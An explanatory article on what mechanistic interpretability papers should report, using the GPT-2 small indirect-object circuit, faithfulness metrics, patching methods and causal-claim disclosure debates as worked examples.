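# What mechanistic interpretability papers should report: metrics, data, decoding settings and where to put them

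## What a study of a model's internal mechanisms does, and what "reproducible" means

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by identifying which internal parts produce it, and how. Studies of language models usually conclude that certain components carry out a certain task, and support this with a few numbers. Those numbers depend on decisions that can look too small to mention, such as the wording of the prompts or the value that replaces a component's output when a researcher switches it off. Unless a paper reports these decisions, readers cannot tell what the numbers mean and other teams cannot check them.

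A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model's activations are the numbers its layers compute for a particular input. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it gives weights to the tokens so far, and it "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The head then adds the information it gathered to the residual stream, a running total that later layers read from. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

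### The indirect object task and its circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. They called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the mean logit difference (right name minus wrong name) was 3.56. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, since e^3.56 ≈ 35.

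To locate the parts responsible, the researchers compared each clean prompt with a corrupted one that used the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the sentence no longer has a single right answer. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt but replaces the activation at a chosen place with the activation from the other prompt. If the logit difference drops, the original activation carried something needed for the task. Wang and colleagues mostly used a finer version, path patching, which makes the replacement only along chosen connections. They worked backwards from the logits to the heads that feed them, then to the heads that feed those.

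They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Three duplicate-token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Four induction heads, which depend on two previous-token heads, produce much the same signal in another way. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move the signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that three name-mover heads give to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Two negative name movers make "Mary" less likely. The remaining eight heads are backups. When the researchers disabled the name movers, these heads took over the copying, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

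Wang and colleagues checked the whole circuit by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution by overwriting its activation. They overwrote the heads outside the circuit with their mean activation on corrupted prompts. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of it. This percentage is the circuit's faithfulness, a score with several rival formulas. The task is still in use, though GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, calls IOI the most-replicated task in its literature and checks its algorithms against the known heads.

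Researchers can also study units other than heads. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) applied an SAE with 24,576 features to GPT-2 small on IOI to find which features differ between failures and successes. The feature that differed most had an automatic label about cryptographic keys, but it responded to prompts in which one person gives another "the keys". The model failed 42 of those 45 prompts. Removing the feature's contribution reduced the number of correct answers from three to two, so the feature was associated with the failures but was not enough to cause them.

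Moghadasi and Ghaderi also trained a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, to predict failure from the raw activations and from the top 100 SAE features. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. In steering, a researcher adds a vector, often the direction of a feature, to the activations during a run to change the output.

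### A result and its inputs

Each of these numbers is the output of a procedure, and it helps to write the procedure as a function:

result = P(model version, data, intervention, metric, decoding settings, selection rule)

Decoding settings control how next-token scores become text. The selection rule determines which components, features or prompts the result includes. The inputs for Wang and colleagues' 87% figure are as follows.

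| Input | Value behind the 87% |
|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-2 small |
| Data | Sentences from 15 templates, in both orders of the names, with random one-token names, places and objects |
| Intervention | Overwrite heads outside the circuit, position by position, with their mean over three-name prompts from the same template; leave the MLPs running |
| Metric | Mean logit difference of the circuit as a share of the full model's |
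| Decoding settings | None: the researchers read the logits for one next token and generated no text |
| Selection rule | Trace back from the logits by path patching; keep backup heads whose effect exceeds 2% |

If a report omits one row, its number could belong to any of several experiments. For GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI, Wang and colleagues report 99.3% and Moghadasi and Ghaderi report 79.7%. The lower figure is outside the range of the earlier work, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe it as within that range, and the two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the right name outscored the wrong name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated three tokens by greedy decoding (always taking the top-scoring token) and required the first word to match the right name exactly, so a prompt fails if a word other than the two names scores highest. The right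 name gets only 49% of the probability on average in Wang and colleagues' data, which leaves plenty of room for such failures.

The prompts also differed. Without the 45 "keys" prompts, Moghadasi and Ghaderi's accuracy would be 236 out of 255, or 92.5%. Nobody can tell how much of the gap to 99.3% comes from the data and how much from the scoring, because the keys prompts might pass the looser test.

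Two papers can also name the same model but study different weights. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) also reports an IOI circuit in GPT-2, but in a copy that was first fine-tuned on a thousand IOI sentences. That circuit may differ from the one Wang and colleagues found in the ordinary model.

A circuit's score can depend on the prompts used to test it. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the original circuit on new prompts. It scored 0.895 on the usual kind, close to the published 87%. The score rose to 1.285 when they added a sentence that repeats the indirect object ("Mary was happy"), and to 2.586 with a further repetition. A score above 1 means that the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Nainani and colleagues traced the high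 scores to the ablation used in the test. It cut the paths that would have registered the second "Mary" but kept the path that registers the second "John", which in effect gave the circuit the answer.

A model may use different circuits even for ordinary IOI prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt that the model gets right, and finds that the circuits fall into clusters. They vary mainly with the order of the two roles in GPT-2 small, and more with the wording in Pythia, another family of small models.

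The 26 heads keep 87% of the behaviour with every MLP in the model still active, as "leave the MLPs running" in the intervention row specifies, so the figure doesn't measure what the heads can do alone. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, which means the model now preferred the wrong name.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) gives the clearest numbers on how selection rules affect circuit size. It counts the edges (connections between components) that an IOI circuit needs to reach a chosen level of faithfulness. A standard model needs 512 edges at 70% faithfulness, 4,000 at 90% and 16,000 at 95%. An adversarially trained model needs 1,000 edges at both 70% and 90%, and 2,000 at 95%. The standard model therefore has the smaller circuit at 70% but one eight times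 larger at 95%. The paper does not call anything below 85% faithfulness a circuit. This cutoff is reasonable, but it is also a selection rule, so readers need to know about it.

Some descriptions of the original circuit already count its heads loosely. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, list 18 heads in six groups, which is the count without the eight backup heads. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, give 10 heads, which matches the total of the duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover heads.

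A paper can state its inputs briefly. *CircuitKIT* lists most of them for its IOI run in one sentence: six named algorithms on GPT-2 small, at the level of whole components, with one hyperparameter value, seed 42, and 256 examples each for finding and evaluating the circuit.

### Reproduction, replication and robustness

"Reproducible" has no settled meaning. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a "bewildering range" of related terms that are used in conflicting ways. It also notes that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its definitions of reproducibility and replicability to match the rest of science, so an older computer-science paper may use the two terms the opposite way from a newer one. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues use "replicable"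 only for work with new data and "robust" for a new implementation on the same data. *Stability is Stable* (2023) summarises the current definitions of the ACM and the US National Academies, which are broader and allow both data and methods to change in a replication. The broader definitions suit interpretability better, because a second team will often write its own code and choose another model at the same time.

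Reproduction means obtaining the reported result again with the original code and data. For IOI, someone would run the code that Wang and colleagues released and check whether they get a mean logit difference of 3.56 and a faithfulness of 87%. It would help to know how close counts as a match, because the paper gives 3.56 in one place and 3.55 in another for the same kind of prompt. The exact prompt files also matter. Wang and colleagues computed their mean activations from about seven corrupted prompts per template, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the faithfulness score rises with that number.

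Reproducing a result depends on having the code at a fixed version, the weights, the prompts and the seeds, though few readers want these details in the prose. Reproduction is also a limited test, because released code may contain mistakes, as Pineau and colleagues note, and a rerun will repeat them.

Replication tests the claim again with a new implementation, new data or a new model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the IOI circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium. They say "reproduce", but this is replication because the model is different. They found every kind of component again, but the explanation of the negative name movers did not carry over. In GPT-2 small, these heads attend to all the names, and Wang and colleagues guessed that they hedge the prediction. The one in GPT-2 Medium attends only to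 the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's score, which helps the model predict the correct name. It had the largest effect of any head on the logit difference.

A replicator needs the rule behind each label, stated precisely enough to apply to a model outside the original study. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), which follows the IOI circuit through the training of other models, counts a head as a name mover if its copying score exceeds 10%. The paper concedes that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but another team can apply or dispute a stated threshold, which it can't do with a label alone. Earlier work had called one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. When Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 passages of general text, the previous token got the largest weight in only 42% of cases. Whether that refutes the label depends on the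 rule used to assign it.

Pineau and colleagues cite a 2019 count that suggests much of this knowledge stays with authors. Attempts to replicate 255 machine-learning papers succeeded 63.5% of the time overall, 85% when the original authors helped, and 4% when they did not reply. Pineau and colleagues point out that authors with sound results may be more willing to help, so the gap may overstate the effect of missing information. But the gap is so large that missing information probably explains some of it.

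A result is robust if it survives reasonable changes of method. The IOI circuit's faithfulness score is not very robust. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the ablation. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, and in the version closest to the original hypothesis the median went well above 100%. Using activations from a single corrupted prompt, instead of the mean that Wang and colleagues used, lowered the score, as did ablating at every position in the sentence. Some combinations gave scores below zero. None of these choices is unusual, since Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method.

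The 87% is still informative if, as Miller and colleagues argue, the choice of ablation is part of what the test measures. Overwriting with zeros also destroys the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to include the components that supply it to pass. Overwriting with a mean preserves that information and tests only the choice between names. On this reading, a paper that claims robustness has to list the alternative ablations tried, give the score for each, and say which of them measure the same thing as the original test.

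## Stating what is claimed and what the claim assumes

Even when a score stays stable under every reasonable change of method, it can be unclear what researchers may conclude from it. They can use one experiment to support four different claims: that a component's activity correlates with a behaviour, that the component affects the behaviour, that it is necessary or sufficient for the behaviour, and that it is the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

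Some of these claims hold for the three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, and others don't. Wang and colleagues found that the more attention one of these heads gives to a name, the more strongly it writes that name to the output, with a correlation above 0.81. They also found that patching the direct paths from the heads to the logits reduced the logit difference, so the heads affect the answer. But the heads are not necessary, because backup heads take over when researchers disable all three. They are not sufficient either, because they depend on the S-inhibition heads to direct their attention to the right name. None of these measurements is enough to establish the claim about the mechanism, which is that the model finds the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one.

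Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme to sort interpretability claims into associations, interventions and counterfactuals. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, because something earlier in the model could influence both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can say that the intervention changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). A counterfactual claim concerns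 a single case, for example that a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt it answered.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for claims about editing specified activations, since anyone with the model can rerun the same prompt with the edit. Their view is more convincing when the edit is meant to change a concept such as honesty, because nobody has independently established which activations represent honesty.

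| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Correlates | Activations predict the behaviour on new inputs | The inputs, the rule for labelling the behaviour, and the score of a baseline such as an untrained model |
| Affects | The output changes when researchers change the activation | The place, the replacement value, the metric and the size of the change |
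| Necessary | The behaviour fails without the component | The ablation, how large a drop counts as failure, and whether other components can compensate |
| Sufficient | The behaviour survives without the rest | What "the rest" includes and what the researchers left running |
| Is the mechanism | An account of the steps survives tests against rival accounts | The assumptions, the rivals, and what result would count against the account |

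The last row is the hardest to satisfy because several explanations can fit the same evidence. Joshi and colleagues call a set of explanations like this an equivalence class, and evidence that can't distinguish between its members identifies only the class. Wang and colleagues found an example when they built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. The smaller circuit was more faithful by this measure, but they preferred the larger one because the smaller one did much worse when they removed further heads at random or by class.

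### The argument for disclosing assumptions

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for an observed effect to support the stated causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that authors should have to state these assumptions. They note that interpretability researchers use causal terms such as "circuit" and "mediator", and argue that readers cannot evaluate a causal claim without knowing the conditions under which the data would support it. They say that every common method depends on such conditions and that the usual metrics do not test them. A circuit can score well on faithfulness without causing the behaviour. Because authors rarely state their assumptions, other researchers discover the failed ones later, one at a time.

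Lin and Liu follow the example of econometrics. An economist who claims that a training scheme raises wages has to say why the people who joined it are comparable with those who did not. Stating this reason gives critics something specific to challenge, though it has not ended disputes among economists.

| Method | Assumptions Lin and Liu list | Usual metric, and how it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
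| Activation patching | The chosen components cover all the causal paths (circuit completeness); patching does not activate a path that is normally idle (pathway exclusivity); the metric captures the behaviour of interest (metric sufficiency) | Change in logit difference, which can come through an idle or parallel path |
| Sparse autoencoders | The dictionary matches the model's own features (basis recoverability); features do not split into simpler ones (atomicity); each stands for one concept (monosemanticity); none that matter are missing (feature completeness) | Change in behaviour under steering, which shows that a feature has an effect but not that the dictionary is the right one |
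| Causal abstraction: matching activations to the variables of a simple algorithm | The match holds under intervention (alignment faithfulness); the search found a real match and not a statistical accident (optimisation validity) | Alignment score, which can be high for a spurious match |
| Probing with ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace (causal locality); ablation removes all of it (intervention completeness); the change in behaviour reflects the concept (behavioural sufficiency) | Effect of the ablation, which can be zero because the concept is spread out |

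Some of these assumptions have failed in practice. Lin and Liu cite work in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one, which makes it hard to treat either dictionary as the model's own set of features.

They propose five requirements for any paper that makes a causal claim:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy, meaning the method and reasoning that are supposed to support it.
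3. Include a numbered section of identification assumptions, and for each one say what it asserts, why it is plausible and what evidence there is for it.
4. For each core assumption, give a test that could refute it, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu state the fourth requirement inconsistently. In their opening statement, they ask authors to test or stress at least one core assumption, which is much less work than covering all of them. Requiring at least one seems a more realistic condition for publication.

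Their premise that metrics do not test assumptions is true of a faithfulness score but too broad in general. Wang and colleagues also ran a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the two logit differences. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the two should stay close whichever heads the researchers remove. If a model has two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task, and researchers have found only one, that circuit will be perfectly faithful. But when they remove its heads from both, the full model can still perform the task using the other circuit, so the two logit differences will diverge.

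Random sets of heads and whole classes of heads produced only small gaps. A greedy search, which picked heads one by one to maximize the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference (a different quantity from the 87% faithfulness score). This directly tests circuit completeness, the first assumption in the table, and the circuit failed the test. Wang and colleagues report the failure in both their introduction and their results.

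### What the audit can and cannot show

Lin and Liu audited ten papers, chosen deliberately to cover several methods, to show that the problem is widespread. One person coded each paper. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five treated a validation metric as causal support without separating the two, three did so in part, and two, both critiques of existing methods, separated them.

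Two people then coded 30 papers independently and again found no dedicated section. The number of papers they judged to have substituted a metric for an assumption was 19 under a strict rule for settling disagreements and 26 under a permissive one. They agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.43 on metric substitution. When another coder coded the same 30 records, kappa against the settled codes was 0.08 on disclosure and 0.25 on substitution.

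The coders in this larger audit saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. The question about a dedicated section concerns the main text, so the coders would have counted zero out of 30 even if every paper had one. Lin and Liu nonetheless describe this zero as their robust finding. The substitution count has a similar weakness, because a paper may report a metric in its abstract and discuss the assumptions later. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the coding covers only abstracts and that the exact counts are sensitive to the coding rules. They also argue that the low kappa supports their case, since coders would easily agree on clear disclosures. That may be so, but an unclear rubric or too little text would also lower kappa.

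In the ten-paper audit, the coder did search the main texts, but some of the descriptions are unreliable. Lin and Liu record no test in Wang and colleagues' paper that could have refuted its claim, although the paper includes a completeness test. They also write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways, although Wang and colleagues discovered an example, the backup heads, and described it at length. Lin and Liu say that Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study of sparse autoencoders at Anthropic concerned features in GPT-2, but it used a one-layer transformer. These mistakes make it risky to rely on the audit's finer judgements, such as who substituted what for what, but they don't affect the finding that no paper had a dedicated section, which is easy to check.

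Lin and Liu say their position does not depend on how common the problem is, and they answer three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering and does not need causal theory. They reply that researchers who hold this view can avoid the requirement by describing their results without causal language, though this is difficult in practice because Lin and Liu count even "circuit" as causal vocabulary. The second is that formal disclosure is premature in a young field. They reply that they are not imposing any one causal framework, only asking authors to state the assumptions their experiments already require. The third is that authors will paste in standard paragraphs. Lin and Liu partly concede this and suggest guidance to help reviewers tell substantive statements from perfunctory ones.

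### The subspace-patching illusion

Pathway exclusivity can fail in subspace patching, where researchers replace only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change a model's answer through a path that the model does not normally use. This failure is easy to miss.

One example is a network small enough to check by hand. For an input x, its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is the third unit's value plus twice the second's. The output therefore equals x, and the signal passes through the third unit, because the first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always zero.

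If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run on x = 5, along the direction that weights the first two units equally, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would also give 5, but this patch leaves the third unit unchanged. It transfers the difference between the inputs from the disconnected first unit to the second unit, which can affect the output but never does on real inputs.

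Makelov and colleagues then looked for a direction in GPT-2 small that encodes which of the two names in an IOI prompt comes first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by optimising the effect of patching it. They applied it to the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and to the residual stream just after that layer. The scores below give the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed. A score above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

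| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

If the MLP carried the position of the names, patching all of it should also have worked, but doing so made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, all three patches worked, so the same search method found a direction that the model appears to use. A paper that reported only the top row would present both directions as successes.

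*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". The team, which includes the developers of DAS, reran the IOI search and got similar results, so the dispute is about how to interpret them. The two groups disagree partly over the metric. The MLP patch removed 46.7% of the logit difference but changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues read as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so three patches of this size together would change the answer. Readers need both figures to follow the argument.

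Wu, Geiger and colleagues also claim that the test for an illusion rejects good explanations. They apply it to the third unit of the small network, which both sides agree carries the signal. Once they remove the part of that direction that cannot affect the output, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5. However, this result depends on how the remaining vector is scaled. Its length is about 0.45, and they patch with it as it is, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 gives 5 again and removes the counterexample, although Wu, Geiger and colleagues state that rescaling would strengthen it. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, because the network has only one output, so this toy example cannot show whether the test works. The −8% result for the whole MLP does not depend on a choice of scaling and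 is better evidence.

Makelov and colleagues also tried factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and found the same pattern. Wu, Geiger and colleagues make the fair criticism that Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction in this experiment to a single pair of facts, so it may only produce the answer it was fitted to produce. This criticism applies less to the IOI experiment, where Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

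They also discuss the assumptions behind their own interpretation. They assume that heads and MLPs are meaningful units. If researchers may change the small network's coordinates freely, the illusory direction becomes the faithful one. They also concede that the real MLP might contain two subspaces whose effects normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely, partly because random weights gave the same result and partly because the cancellation would have to happen in layer after layer. This discussion includes most of what Lin and Liu ask for, but not in a numbered section, and the audit gives it only partial credit. Reviewers who apply the rule should check whether a paper states its assumptions before checking whether they have a section of their own.

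### The dispute over group operations

Researchers can also disagree about a mechanism even when they have a complete mathematical description of the task. A mathematical group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Several teams have trained small networks (not language models) to take two such operations and predict the operation that has the same effect as doing both.

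*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes two incompatible explanations of how neural networks compute group operations. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) claimed that the networks use representations, which assign a matrix to each group element so that combining elements becomes multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and type of network and argued that the networks use an algorithm based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one.

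Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a structure that both teams had overlooked. The networks store a small set of vectors, and the matrices only shuffle these vectors among themselves. For rearrangements of five objects, a typical set has five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, and the neurons' contributions add up to a score that tends to be highest for the correct answer.

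To compare the explanations, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned each one into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, so an explanation is useful only if it makes the program faster while keeping the guaranteed minimum close to the exact accuracy. The program does not assume the explanation is correct, so a wrong explanation can lower the guaranteed minimum but cannot raise it above the true accuracy. With the new explanation, the program ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone.

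This is stricter than a faithfulness score because it doesn't depend on a choice of ablation or a sample of prompts. But it leaves more than half of the networks without a guarantee of 95%, and even a good guarantee doesn't rule out other explanations that would do as well. Trying every input is impossible for a language model, and nobody has shown that guarantees of this kind can scale to language models.

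Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use the dispute to argue for standard audits and attribute the conflict to differences in experimental method. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues attribute it to the overlooked structure and a lack of rigorous evaluation. If they are right, listing assumptions would probably not have settled the dispute, because neither team could list a structure it had not noticed. Lin and Liu's fourth requirement might have helped more, since a team that has to say what would count against its explanation has a reason to look for such evidence.

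### Saying how far a claim extends

Every claim also covers some range of models and inputs, and authors often leave readers to guess it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes a model instance, defined by its architecture, initial weights and training data, from the population of models that a researcher wants to learn about. Researchers study instances but usually hope to say something about the population. Trott suggests that they state in which respects they expect a finding to carry over, and proposes five:

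- **Function:** other models have components that do the same job.
- **Development:** the components appear at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** they sit at a similar depth in the model.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

A finding can hold in one of these respects and fail in another. Trott tracked heads that attend to the previous token through the training of Pythia models in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds per size. In almost every case, strong previous-token attention emerged at around 1,000 training steps (roughly two billion tokens), and it came earlier and rose more steeply in the larger models. The heads' location varied much more, especially between sizes. A researcher who had studied one of these models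 could reasonably predict that another would develop such a head, and roughly when, but not where. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they do for the model, and all the models came from one family with the same training data.

The range of inputs matters just as much. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts with an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", that repeats the indirect object. The model ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that Wang and colleagues say their analysis does not cover. They could therefore state briefly that their circuit describes GPT-2 small on two-name sentences from 15 templates, in which only the subject's name repeats, and that the head numbers apply to that model alone.

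## Defining the metric for a circuit

To compute a faithfulness score, researchers have to choose which quantity to measure in the model's output, such as the logit difference, and how to remove the rest of the model. Either choice can change the score considerably, so the score's definition should include both.

Papers define "faithfulness" differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines it as a distance between the outputs of the circuit and the full model, so a perfect circuit scores 0. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as a ratio, with a perfect circuit scoring 1. A faithfulness of 0.1 would be fairly good in the first paper and very poor in the second.

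### The quantity read from the output

Most circuit studies use one of five quantities. In the formulas below, "right" and "wrong" are the correct token and the wrong token chosen for comparison, and t runs over every token the model could produce.

| Metric | Formula for one prompt | Value for a perfect circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference (LD) | logit(right) − logit(wrong) | Same as the full model's |
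| Probability | P(right) = e^logit(right) ÷ Σ e^logit(t) | Same as the full model's |
| KL divergence | Σ P_full(t) × ln[P_full(t) ÷ P_circuit(t)] | 0 |
| Accuracy | 1 if the right token has the highest logit, otherwise 0 | Same as the full model's |
| Logit difference recovered | 100 × LD_circuit ÷ LD_full | 100% |

Probability is easier to understand than a logit difference, but the same change in logit difference can change the probability by very different amounts. Suppose only two tokens are possible, so that P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−LD), where LD is the logit difference. If a component adds 2 to a logit difference of 0, the probability of the right token rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If it adds 2 to a logit difference of 4, the probability rises from 0.982 to 0.998. The first increase in probability is about 25 times larger than the second.

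Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide based on their own practice, similarly say that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They trust the logit difference most because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component can easily shift the logit difference by a fixed amount, whereas its effect on the probability depends on what the other components have already added.

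The metrics can also rank circuits differently. The table below compares three invented circuits, each 2 logits away from the full model, again assuming two possible tokens.

| LD of full model → circuit | LD recovered | Probability of the right token | KL divergence | Right answer on top? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 6 | 150% | 0.982 → 0.998 | 0.02 | Yes, in both |
| 4 → 2 | 50% | 0.982 → 0.881 | 0.07 | Yes, in both |
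| 1 → −1 | −100% | 0.731 → 0.269 | 0.46 | Only in the full model |

The first two circuits are equally far from the full model by percentage recovered, but the first is much closer by KL divergence. Accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Accuracy is suitable for a final check of whether a circuit gets the answers right, as Heimersheim and Nanda say, but it is a poor guide while researchers are still searching for components, because it ignores any contribution too small to change the top answer.

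The logit difference also has a weakness. A corrupted prompt often makes the model confident in the wrong answer, so any patch that only damages the model will lower that answer's logit and increase the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately to rule this out.

Probability can miss components that work against the right answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested whether patching detects the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small. They corrupted IOI prompts by changing the second "John" to "Mary", restored the clean activation of one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's. The logit difference detected both negative heads, but probability detected only one. On the corrupted prompts, the model gave the original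 answer an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The missed head lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was only 0.0005, and probability missed both heads while the logit difference still detected them.

The metric can also favour one hypothesis over another. Meng and colleagues (2022) had proposed that models recall facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, while processing the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL on prompts about such facts and compared the total effect at the last subject token with the total effect at the middle subject tokens. The ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured the logit difference. Reporting only probability would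 make the hypothesis look much stronger than reporting only the logit difference.

### Averaging and baselines

A circuit's score over many prompts depends on whether we average before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has 3 and 1.5. If we average first, the circuit's mean is 2.25 and the model's is 2.5, so the circuit recovers 90% and appears to fall short of the model. If we divide first, the circuit recovers 75% on one prompt and 150% on the other, for a mean of 112.5%, so it appears to overshoot the model.

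Averaging first weights each prompt's percentage by the full model's logit difference on that prompt: (4 × 75% + 1 × 150%) ÷ 5 = 90%. Dividing first gives every prompt the same weight, including prompts where the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If the full model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt enters the average as 10,000%.

Miller and colleagues found prompts on which the IOI circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent. Wang and colleagues got their 87% by averaging before dividing, and dividing first gave substantially higher scores. Even without the outliers, the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they encourage researchers to evaluate the worst case as well as the average.

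Averaging before dividing seems the better default because it keeps a few prompts where the model doesn't clearly favor one answer from dominating the result, though it hides the spread across prompts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* makes the order clear without extra text by writing an average over the dataset in both the numerator and the denominator of its formula.

That formula also subtracts a baseline, as many recent ones do:

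faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the chosen metric and "empty" means the model with every component ablated. With this baseline, a circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0, but other scores change too. If the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has 3, the circuit recovers 75% without a baseline. With the baseline, it recovers 67% if the empty model's difference is 1, and 80% if it is −1.

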